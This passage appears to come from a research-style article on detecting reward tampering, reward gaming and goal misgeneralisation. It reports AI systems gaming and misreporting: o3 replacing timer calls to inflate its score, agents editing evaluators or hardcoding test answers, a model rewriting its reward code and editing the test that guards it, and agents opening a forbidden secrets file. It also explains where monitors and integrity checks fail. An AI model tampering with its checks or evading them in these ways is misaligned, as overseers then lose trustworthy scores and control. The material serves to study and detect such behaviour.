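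Whether an action counts as either kind of tampering depends on where the designers draw a boundary. Using the square that changes $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ is tampering only if the designers have declared that square part of the reward function. A robot can also change what its camera sees by turning its head, without tampering with its input. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its inputs when it changes the relationship between the relevant facts and the sensor reading beyond the range the designers intended. They regard this as a special kind of reward gaming, so the distinction between gaming and tampering is unclear here. In software tasks the boundary is usually easier to state, for example as a list of files the agent must not edit.

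### How an integrity check works

An integrity check compares the reward process with what it should be. It needs no opinion on the quality of the agent's work.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts invoices, and a scoring script runs the program on test data. Before the run, the evaluator lists everything the score depends on, including the script, the data and the tools that run them, and computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if the file does. During the run, a process outside the agent's reach logs which files the agent opens. Afterwards, the evaluator recomputes the hashes, runs the agent's program in a clean environment with an untouched copy of the script, and compares the new score with the reported one.

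| Protected files | Reported and recomputed scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Agree | No tampering found |
| Changed | Agree | A harmless edit, or a failed attempt |
| Changed | Differ | Tampering, unless the agent was repairing a real bug |
| Unchanged | Differ | Random variation, or tampering that left the files alone |

The last row matters because many tricks leave every protected file intact. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a common Python testing tool that runs the submitted code and also loads files submitted with it. A submission can end the test run early in a way that looks like success, return objects that count as equal to anything, or include a settings file that turns reported failures into passes. Hashing the original tests would not reveal any of these tricks, so the researchers add a strict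 evaluator that blocks all three by running the solution without the testing tool and comparing its output as plain text.

An access log can record acts that change neither the files nor the score. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) asked three Claude models to replace a leaked credential and told them not to open a file containing other services' secrets. A sensor recorded every opening of that file, and the models opened it in 11 of 24 runs. A grader that checked only the system's final state would have missed this.

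This wasn't reward tampering, and it may not have been deliberate either. The agents had searched a whole folder for leftover copies of the key, and the search opened every file in it. Some had filtered the forbidden file out of the displayed results, as if the rule were only against looking. When Ghosh added a paragraph spelling out that such searches broke the rule, the count fell to 0 of 24. An access log can establish that an agent crossed a boundary, but not why. (Ghosh's company licenses related tasks commercially.)

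Some benchmarks now run these checks routinely. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, keeps the marking criteria out of the agent's environment until the agent has finished. It also compares the grading program's hash with that of the published version and records warning signs, such as altered system packages or a reward file that exists before grading begins. None of these safeguards requires a language model to judge the transcript. That task is harder, and RH-Detect measures how accurately monitors do it.

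### How often agents edit their evaluators

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents compromise an evaluation and which defences stop them. Each run gives an agent a fresh folder with training data, test data, a training script and an evaluation script. The agent proposes edits to improve a machine-learning model, and the benchmark then trains and scores it. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences.

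The benchmark tracks two kinds of compromise. In evaluator tampering, the agent modifies the code that computes or reports the score. In train/test leakage, the training script reads the held-out test data or its answers. Leakage leaves the reward function intact, so it isn't tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. The detectors combine the evaluator's hash, a log of file accesses, and the gap between the reported score and a trusted one. A gap alone counts as inconclusive.

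Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks that attempted both kinds of compromise, with 120 runs for each defence and each of two language models. The results were the same in every run.

| Defence | Evaluator tampering | Train/test leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Score with an untouched copy of the evaluator | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Deny the training script access to test data | Succeeds | Blocked |
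| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Agents whose prompt asked them to improve the score and did not mention cheating tried to edit the evaluator in about half of the runs. The log showed no attempts at leakage. Scoring with an untouched copy of the evaluator reduced successful tampering from half of the runs to none, but lengthened the median running time by 25–31%.

The defences are convincing, but the 50% figure is weak evidence about how often agents try to cheat. Any edit to the evaluation script counts as an attempt, even if the agent only meant to tidy it. Many runs with an unprotected evaluator did, however, report scores well above the trusted ones. The two models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen from 2024, are small and old, and could have edited the wrong file out of confusion. Atinafu and Cohen also used two agent designs in equal numbers, so a 50% rate could mean that one design nearly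 always edited the evaluator and the other hardly ever did. The finding of no leakage is uncertain too, because the log can miss files that the training script reads through a separate program.

The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control runs. However, the control agent made no edits, so this result doesn't show whether they would flag an honest agent that repaired a bug in the evaluator.

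### How o3 altered a timer

In 2025, METR caught a much stronger model, an early version of OpenAI's o3, tampering with its score. OpenAI described the case that April in o3's system card, a report on the model's safety tests. METR had asked the model to make a computation run faster on a graphics chip, and a scoring function timed the result. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with this function, for example by replacing the calls to the timer so that they recorded a minimal running time. The program then received an implausibly high score, whatever its real speed.

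The fake improvement was conspicuous because it was so large. If o3 had reported a gain of 20%, the score alone would probably not have raised suspicion. Hashing the scoring file might not have revealed the tampering, because a program can replace a timer in memory while it runs and leave the file on disk unchanged. The reliable check is to time the program with a clock outside the agent's environment. If that clock measures ten milliseconds for a computation and the scoring function reports one millisecond, something is wrong with the scoring function.

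An outside clock would expose this kind of tampering without any access to the model's reasoning. OpenAI's summary therefore seems too pessimistic here in concluding that reliable detection of reward hacking will likely require analysis of a model's internal reasoning. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) cites another case from METR's tests, in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission. Testers could detect such a stub, also without access to the model's reasoning, by submitting an answer known to be wrong.

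The rate of 5 runs in 24 is for one task, but o3 tried to hack its reward in roughly 1% of all of METR's task attempts.

### An experiment that trained models towards tampering

A year earlier, researchers had asked whether a model that learned to cheat in small ways would go on to tamper with its reward. Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), trained language models on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, later repeated the sequence with slight changes and described each step:

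1. The model earns reward for agreeing with a user's opinions. The original version used political opinions, and the repeat used philosophical ones.
2. A user asks for a rating of some deliberately bad poems, meant for a university application. The model earns reward for a generous rating.
3. A user asks the model to confirm that a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete. Some of the model's own items are unfinished, and it earns reward for claiming otherwise. This task has two variants.
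4. In the final test, which the researchers never used for training, a user asks how many training episodes have taken place. No file contains the answer. But the model can find a mock copy of the code that computes its reward, next to a test that checks whether anyone has altered that code.

To tamper, the model had to rewrite the reward code so that it returned a higher number. To conceal this, it also had to edit the test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of tampering in the original study below 1%. Concealment required both edits, so it can't have been more common than tampering. Neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

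McKee-Reid and colleagues' repeat was small and used only GPT-4o-mini. With the original training method, they saw no tampering in three runs, but two of those ended early because the model had produced too few successful examples to learn from. They then collected examples differently, showing the model its reward and letting it reflect and try again up to four times. After training on these examples, the model tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. In one case it wrote beforehand that its edit would "trick the oversight into giving me a higher score".

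Later reviewers treat the original study with caution. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) groups it with controlled stress tests, which researchers build to elicit behaviour that is otherwise hard to isolate. Uuk and colleagues rate its evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Their main objection is that the task sequence was artificial, so the study shows that models can progress from flattery to tampering but not that they would in ordinary training.

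The o3 case partly answers this objection, because METR was testing a commercial model on a research task and had not set out to teach it to cheat. Denison and colleagues' experiment is still a good illustration of a weakness in detection. The test for tampering was in the same folder as the reward code, and an agent that could edit one could edit the other.

### Where the records stop helping

The obvious remedy is to keep the log outside the agent's reach and have a separate process sign each entry with a secret key. In a demonstration, *Truthgate* (2026) deleted four entries from a signed record and adjusted the hashes to match, but the record still failed verification.

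A signature on a record protects only what the recorder captured. Ghosh's sensor monitors a list of named files, so it would miss an agent that read a copy made before the run. Evaluators can also misread a sound record. The first scoring program in *Truthgate* treated the result of a whole chain of commands as the test result, so it counted a pass if the test failed and the next command succeeded. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process can work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They argue for designing agents that have no incentive to tamper.

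An agent can also tamper with its reward function by avoiding a correction to it. In one version of the grid world, the reward function initially rewards the agent for collecting rocks by mistake, and a user corrects it whenever the agent passes by. An agent that collects rocks therefore has a reason to detour around the user. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the designers assumed that the agent would not avoid the user. A hash check would show that the reward function was unaltered, so the evaluator would have to notice that a correction had not taken place.

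Sensors are harder to check than code. An evaluator can run a scoring program on any input and see whether the output is right, but can't test the link between the world and a sensor this way, because that requires knowing the true state of the world. In the self-driving car example, an untouched copy of the scoring program would return the same high score because it would receive the same false GPS position. A second instrument, such as the car's odometer, would expose the fault if the agent couldn't interfere with that instrument too. If there is no second instrument and nobody knows the correct reading, the evaluator has nothing to compare the sensor's reading with.

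Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, covering the lens also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason not to. The agent doesn't have this reason if only the reward function uses the camera.

One theoretical proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw sensor reading. If a car tampered with its sensor to show that it had arrived, its own model of the road might still place it far from its destination. The proposal works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, so the problem becomes reading the agent's internal state instead of checking a sensor.

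Records are least useful for detecting reward tampering when the reward comes from people. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If the algorithms do this, and are intended to show people useful content, they are already tampering with their reward. The records wouldn't reveal it, because every like would be genuine, no file would change, the access log would show nothing unusual, and recounting the likes would give the same total. Asking the users again wouldn't help either, because the influence would have changed what they approve of.

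To find such influence, an evaluator needs to know what people would have approved of without it. Everitt and colleagues discuss an agent based on this comparison, which pursues the goals its users would have given it if it had followed a fixed policy designed to influence them as little as possible. A company could try something similar by randomly assigning people to talk to a model or not, then asking both groups to rate the same answers. A difference would show that the model had changed people's judgement, but not that it had done anything improper, since a good teacher would also change how people rate answers.

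## Reward gaming that breaks no rule

An agent can also game its reward without tampering with the scoring process. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case from GenProg, a system that evolved computer programs. The task was to sort a list, but the checker only tested whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution returned an empty list, which is always in order. An integrity check would have found nothing wrong, because no file had changed and recomputing the score would have given the same result.

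Other hacks of this kind are programs fitted to the visible tests, padded answers, and sycophancy, or flattering users to win their approval.

### Why detection seems to need better evaluation

There is a simple argument that these hacks are hard to detect:

1. A detector needs an observable difference between a hack and honest work.
2. The agent has crossed no boundary, so the difference lies in how well the result serves the intended goal.
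3. Designers adopted the proxy because they could not easily judge how well results serve that goal.
4. Detecting the hack is therefore about as hard as building a better evaluation.

A detector needs an observable difference between reward hacking and legitimate work. That difference can be in how the agent produced its result as well as in the result itself, even when the agent broke no rule. For example, someone reading a program can see that it contains a list of the test inputs and their answers instead of an algorithm, without knowing whether the answers are right.

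Detectability also depends on why the designers settled for a proxy. Often a better evaluation is impractical to run on every answer during training, but a detector can run it on a small sample. Exposing a bad program also takes only one input that it handles wrongly, whereas a full evaluation has to establish that the program works on every input.

So the conclusion doesn't follow in general, although the argument has some force. It would help explain why the language models tested on TRACE were worse at identifying semantic hacks, which subvert the purpose of a requirement, than syntactic ones. Less than a full evaluation can be enough, but how much less depends on the hack.

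### Hidden tests

The standard method for programs is to hold back some of the tests. The agent can see the rest while it works, and the evaluator runs the hidden tests on the finished program. A program that only stores the visible answers will fail the hidden tests because it has no answers for new inputs.

Shortcuts that work some of the time are harder to catch. Suppose a program gives the right output on a share $q$ of all inputs, and the evaluator draws $k$ hidden tests independently at random. The program passes all of them with probability $q^k$. With ten hidden tests:

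| Program | Share of inputs it gets right | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers only | 0% | 0% |
| Crude shortcut | 50% | 0.1% |
| Good shortcut | 90% | 35% |
| Honest program with an overlooked edge case | 95% | 60% |

Hidden tests detect wrong outputs, which are only a rough sign of hacking. Here the good shortcut goes undetected about a third of the time, while the honest program fails 40% of the time. With 50 tests, the shortcut would almost always be caught, but the honest program would fail 92% of the time.

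Gabor and colleagues compared hidden tests with two other methods. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and gave each agent a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a test script and the visible tests, all of which the agent could read and edit. The researchers had removed a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, and the other 145 were clear.

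The main comparison covered three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides running the hidden tests, the researchers checked for changes to the test files and used language models to judge the finished programs. A person then reviewed everything that any of these methods flagged.

Across the three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. The other three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which use a partial method that happens to work on many of the tests. One such method solves small inputs properly and answers 0 for all large ones. The researchers count these as misaligned behaviour but not clear reward hacking, since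 a heuristic might be an honest best effort.

Hidden tests were unreliable at detecting heuristics, as expected from the arithmetic above. Claude Code submitted 30 heuristics on the clear problems, and 24 failed even the visible tests. The other six passed them, and three of those also passed the hidden tests because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

On the clear problems, Claude Code tried three times to hardcode answers. Two of those programs failed visible tests because it had stored only a few of the answers, so the hidden tests weren't needed to catch them. An evaluator counting how often agents try to cheat would miss these two attempts by looking only at programs that passed, though they don't matter for measuring whether scores are inflated.

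The check for changed test files added little. It mostly caught Gemini CLI deleting the test script after a correct program had passed, probably as routine cleanup. Once, after a failed run, Gemini CLI also edited the script to remove the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count that as a hack, although the submitted program was correct.

### Model judges on the same programs

The language-model judges did best. They received the problem statement and the finished program, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5 missed no hacks but wrongly flagged one program as a hack, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four hacks.

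Across all the problems, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judges never saw the tests, so a program written to satisfy the incorrect test looked like an honest mistake.

These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. The researchers reviewed 27 flagged cases and spot-checked some of the others, so a hack that every method missed would usually have counted as honest. Twelve hacks are too few to rank the better judges. Contest programs are also short and self-contained, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges did substantially worse on larger codebases in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks with no honest way to pass.

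Still, the judges' success is good evidence that detection doesn't need a full evaluation. Even when a contest problem is hard to solve, it is easy to see that a program reads its answers from the test file. Heuristics are less obvious, because a judge has to understand the problem to recognise that a program shouldn't answer 0 for large inputs.

Whether heuristics count as hacks also affects the measured hacking rate far more than the judges' errors do. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs as strict reward hacks, but 25.3% when heuristics counted too.

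### Evaluator stress tests

Essays and medical advice have no hidden tests, so an evaluator can instead test the scoring method by changing a feature that should not affect quality and seeing whether the score changes. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) developed this idea into a detection method in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

Suppose a model judge gives two essays 8 out of 10. The evaluator makes two altered copies of each. One keeps the content but strips out the headings, bold type and repetition. The other keeps the presentation but removes the main facts. The scores might then be:

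| Essay | Original | Same content, plain presentation | Same presentation, main facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Padded | 8 | 5 | 7.5 |

The honest essay's score came from its content, and the padded essay's from its presentation. The evaluator only needed to know that the first change left the quality alone and the second did not, which is much easier than judging what each essay deserved. Somebody still has to make that judgement, because cutting repetition, for example, may also remove an explanation that a beginner needed. Shihab and colleagues therefore audit whether their changes preserve the meaning.

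The tests covered language models and reinforcement learning agents. For language models, they used 1,200 examples labelled by people, covering four tasks, two sizes of model, two training methods and two judges. The method caught 78.6% of the hacks (its recall, or true-positive rate), and 74.2% of its flags were correct (its precision). For reinforcement learning agents, the tests used 2,156 runs labelled by experts, from 15 environments and five training algorithms. Recall was 81.7% and precision was 78.4%.

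The reinforcement learning figures are poor evidence for stress tests because they most likely describe the detectors in the paper's first version, which contained no stress tests. That version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (July 2025), reported the same precision and recall, to the first decimal, for six other detectors. It also claimed the same 54.6% reduction in hacking.

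Some of those detectors also needed a measure of the true reward, and getting one is the hard part of the problem. One detector flagged runs where the ratio of proxy reward to true reward departed from normal, and another looked for a falling correlation between the two. Both methods are sensible, but to get that measure the researchers had asked a panel of experts to define the real objective in each environment.

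The language-model results are new in the second version, so they are the better evidence. They are encouraging but not strong. About a quarter of the flags were wrong, and precision depends on how common hacks are in the sample. The reported figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 27% if half of the 1,200 examples were hacks, and about 7% if a fifth were.

Even with better data, the evaluator would still have to guess which feature the model is exploiting, because a test that varies formatting won't expose invented citations. Shihab and colleagues found that the test variations had to be redesigned for each domain. Tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward worked in both domains, but it requires the true reward.

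### Testing for flattery

Sycophancy seems to be the strongest example supporting the argument that detection needs better evaluation. The user's approval is the proxy for a good response, and there is no answer key for checking whether a model praised a poem too highly.

An evaluator can compare a model's ratings of the same poem when the user claims to have written it and when the user says a stranger did. If the model consistently rates poems higher when the user claims to be the author, it is responding to something that has no bearing on their quality. The evaluator can establish this without judging whether the poems are good. The same test works for arguments, by varying which side the user says they favour.

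An evaluator can test for flattery by comparing a model's feedback on the same work when it is presented as the user's own and as a stranger's. This takes many pairs of answers, since one difference could be chance, so the test can show that a model flatters users but not which replies were flattery. Some differences are also appropriate. A good teacher is gentler with a student's own poem than with a stranger's, so the evaluator would do better to compare the ratings and the faults each answer mentions than the tone.

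It also detects only flattery that varies with the user, so a model that praised every poem equally would pass. Catching that model requires an independent standard of quality, such as ratings by critics who have no wish to please the author. User approval can't serve as that standard, as OpenAI found with its flattering ChatGPT.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Padding and flattery can grow gradually during training, so the proxy reward keeps rising after answer quality has peaked. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

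*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model's score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimised answers to score highly on the small ones. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest score from the small reward model is kept, so a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

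To measure how far this selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the small reward model. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. The researchers chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

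For illustration, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and suppose the proxy score simply equals $d$. (In the experiments it rose roughly in proportion to $d$.)

| Answers sampled ($n$) | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best stopping point is 148 samples, but it can't be identified from the proxy column. It depends on $\beta$, which the researchers could estimate only from gold scores. Another reward model with $\beta = 0.1$ could give the same proxy scores while its gold reward was still rising at 60,000 samples.

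A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. The penalty could prevent over-optimisation, but designers would still need gold scores to know how large to make it.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

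### Recent cases, and the price of a reference

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) found over-optimisation in a newer kind of training, in which a judge model marks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked its answers to a separate set of medical questions.

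Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

The stronger judge can be wrong, so the size of the gap between the two scores is weak evidence of hacking. A judge that is always too harsh would produce a gap without any hacking. But a constant bias can't make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that changed with the answers could, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. That makes padding the most plausible explanation for the diverging scores, although they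 ran each condition only once.

*Rubric Dropout* tests a partial remedy, leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that no single trick earns reward every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

Padding can do more damage when the questions have right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after training. After training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon, but 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. On a set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the proxy reward rose.

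In that case the checkpoints show no early period of improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why quality doesn't always rise and then fall. If a proxy gives every answer two points too many, it still ranks them correctly, and picking the highest scorer does no harm. Harm comes from errors that favour the kind of answer optimisation can easily produce. Depending on those errors, quality may keep improving, decline from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore can't assume that early training is safe and check only the later stages.

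These experiments support the argument about better evaluation more than the coding results do, since the researchers found the decline by using a better measure of quality. But that measure didn't have to be cheap enough to train on. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so marking every training answer with it would have been too expensive. Marking 1% of the answers would add only about 20% to the cost of judging and would be enough to notice a decline, though not to find every padded answer.

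A reference can also share the proxy's weaknesses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists this as its main limitation. Its gold reward model was correct by definition, whereas human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. If a model learns to write answers that both the raters and the stronger judge overrate, the two scores will rise together and comparing them won't reveal the gaming.

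## Goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the system may learn either one. The difference shows only in situations where the two goals require different actions.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random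 places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But running right led to the coin in every training level, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin.

"Run to the end" was also a slightly inaccurate description. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two wrong goals, and neither was visible while the coin stayed in its usual place.

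A success rate can make goal misgeneralisation hard to detect. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Many coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect them without pursuing them.

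### Neither a hack nor incompetence

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns low reward because it appears to optimise a different reward.

Goal misgeneralisation produces low reward, which distinguishes it from reward hacking. A hack scores well on the reward in use, whereas the CoinRun agent scores nothing when it misses the coin. Anyone who keeps computing the reward after training can therefore see that something is wrong, but many systems are no longer scored by that point.

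In goal misgeneralisation, unlike incompetence, the agent still behaves capably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

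Langosco and colleagues make "capable" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Either the system is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a device $d$, a fixed rule with no goal. Each explanation averages over many candidates, with prior weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

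A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and its trajectories $\tau$ are, on average, more probable under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of devices without goals, so that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

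Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, and adds that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. One of their examples involves no reinforcement learning. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten dialogues in which the model's turns were questions about the values of two unknown variables in a sum, followed by the answer. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, Gopher still produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer.

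Whether an agent fails through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal affects which remedy works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. Improving that model should reduce incompetence, but if the agent has learned the wrong idea of what is rewarding, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

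### Why training records cannot reveal it

Suppose one CoinRun agent has learned to fetch the coin and another to run to the end. On the training levels they take the same steps and earn the same rewards. A monitor that reads only those trajectories must score both agents alike, so its AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5, however good the monitor is. More levels of the same kind don't help. (Detectors that read internal states have more to go on.)

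Nor does further training favour the intended goal. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a model that mixes several fixed policies. Policy $i$ has weight $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$ and earns average reward $r_i$, and $\bar r$ is the average over the mixture. Gradient ascent on $\bar r$ changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, $r^*$, then

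$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar r).$$

This is positive if policy 1 starts ahead and some worse policy remains in the mixture, so training enlarges the initial lead. If an agent starts with a slight tendency to run right, a correct reward will strengthen that tendency.

Agents can misgeneralise even when their training data could distinguish the intended goal from others. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters and behaved as intended. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly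 reduced misgeneralisation. Both changes are easy to make if the developer knows what to vary.

### How many tests it takes

Detection needs situations in which the goals come apart. Let $q$ be the share of test situations where they lead to different behaviour. If the tests are independent, and the evaluator recognises every difference, the chance that $n$ tests include at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

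| Share of situations that differ ($q$) | 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 26% | 29,956 |

If the learned goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour in a fraction $q$ of situations, an evaluator needs about $3/q$ tests for a 95% chance of detecting a difference, or twice as many if they recognise only half of the differences. A developer who finds nothing in 3,000 tests could easily have missed a difference that arises in 0.01% of situations, which would occur about 100 times in a million uses.

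In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast the risk of unwanted behaviour over many more queries. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if no sampled answer shows it. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they fit a line to the top ten and extrapolate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous requests were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

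Both methods assume that the tests resemble deployment, and goal misgeneralisation is a problem precisely when they don't. If the coin is at the end of every test level, $q$ is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any number of tests. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants when Alice wanted to see her friends. Alice preferred restaurants then, but later began to prefer video calls. No sample of her earlier requests would have shown whether the assistant had learned to book restaurants or to book whatever she preferred. Every training set has fixed features of this kind, and nobody can list them all.

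### Language models with the wrong lesson

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model counterpart of CoinRun. The researchers turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was right for each question, but a model could earn it by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested these models, and others trained on shuffled options, on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

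| Model | Accuracy, trained on shuffled options | Accuracy, trained with A always correct | Share of A answers, trained with A always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 94% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut. The models that took it could often still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B frequently worked out the right number and then chose a different option, usually A. A model judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a simple comparison of numbers found it in 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training on shuffled options.

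About three quarters of the shuffled questions separate the two goals, so a short quiz would expose the problem, but it is hard to know that the questions need shuffling. After a repair, testing only the retrained subject can also miss a remaining problem. Mishra and colleagues retrained the affected models on shuffled maths questions, which brought some of them back to near normal on maths. However, two retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions.

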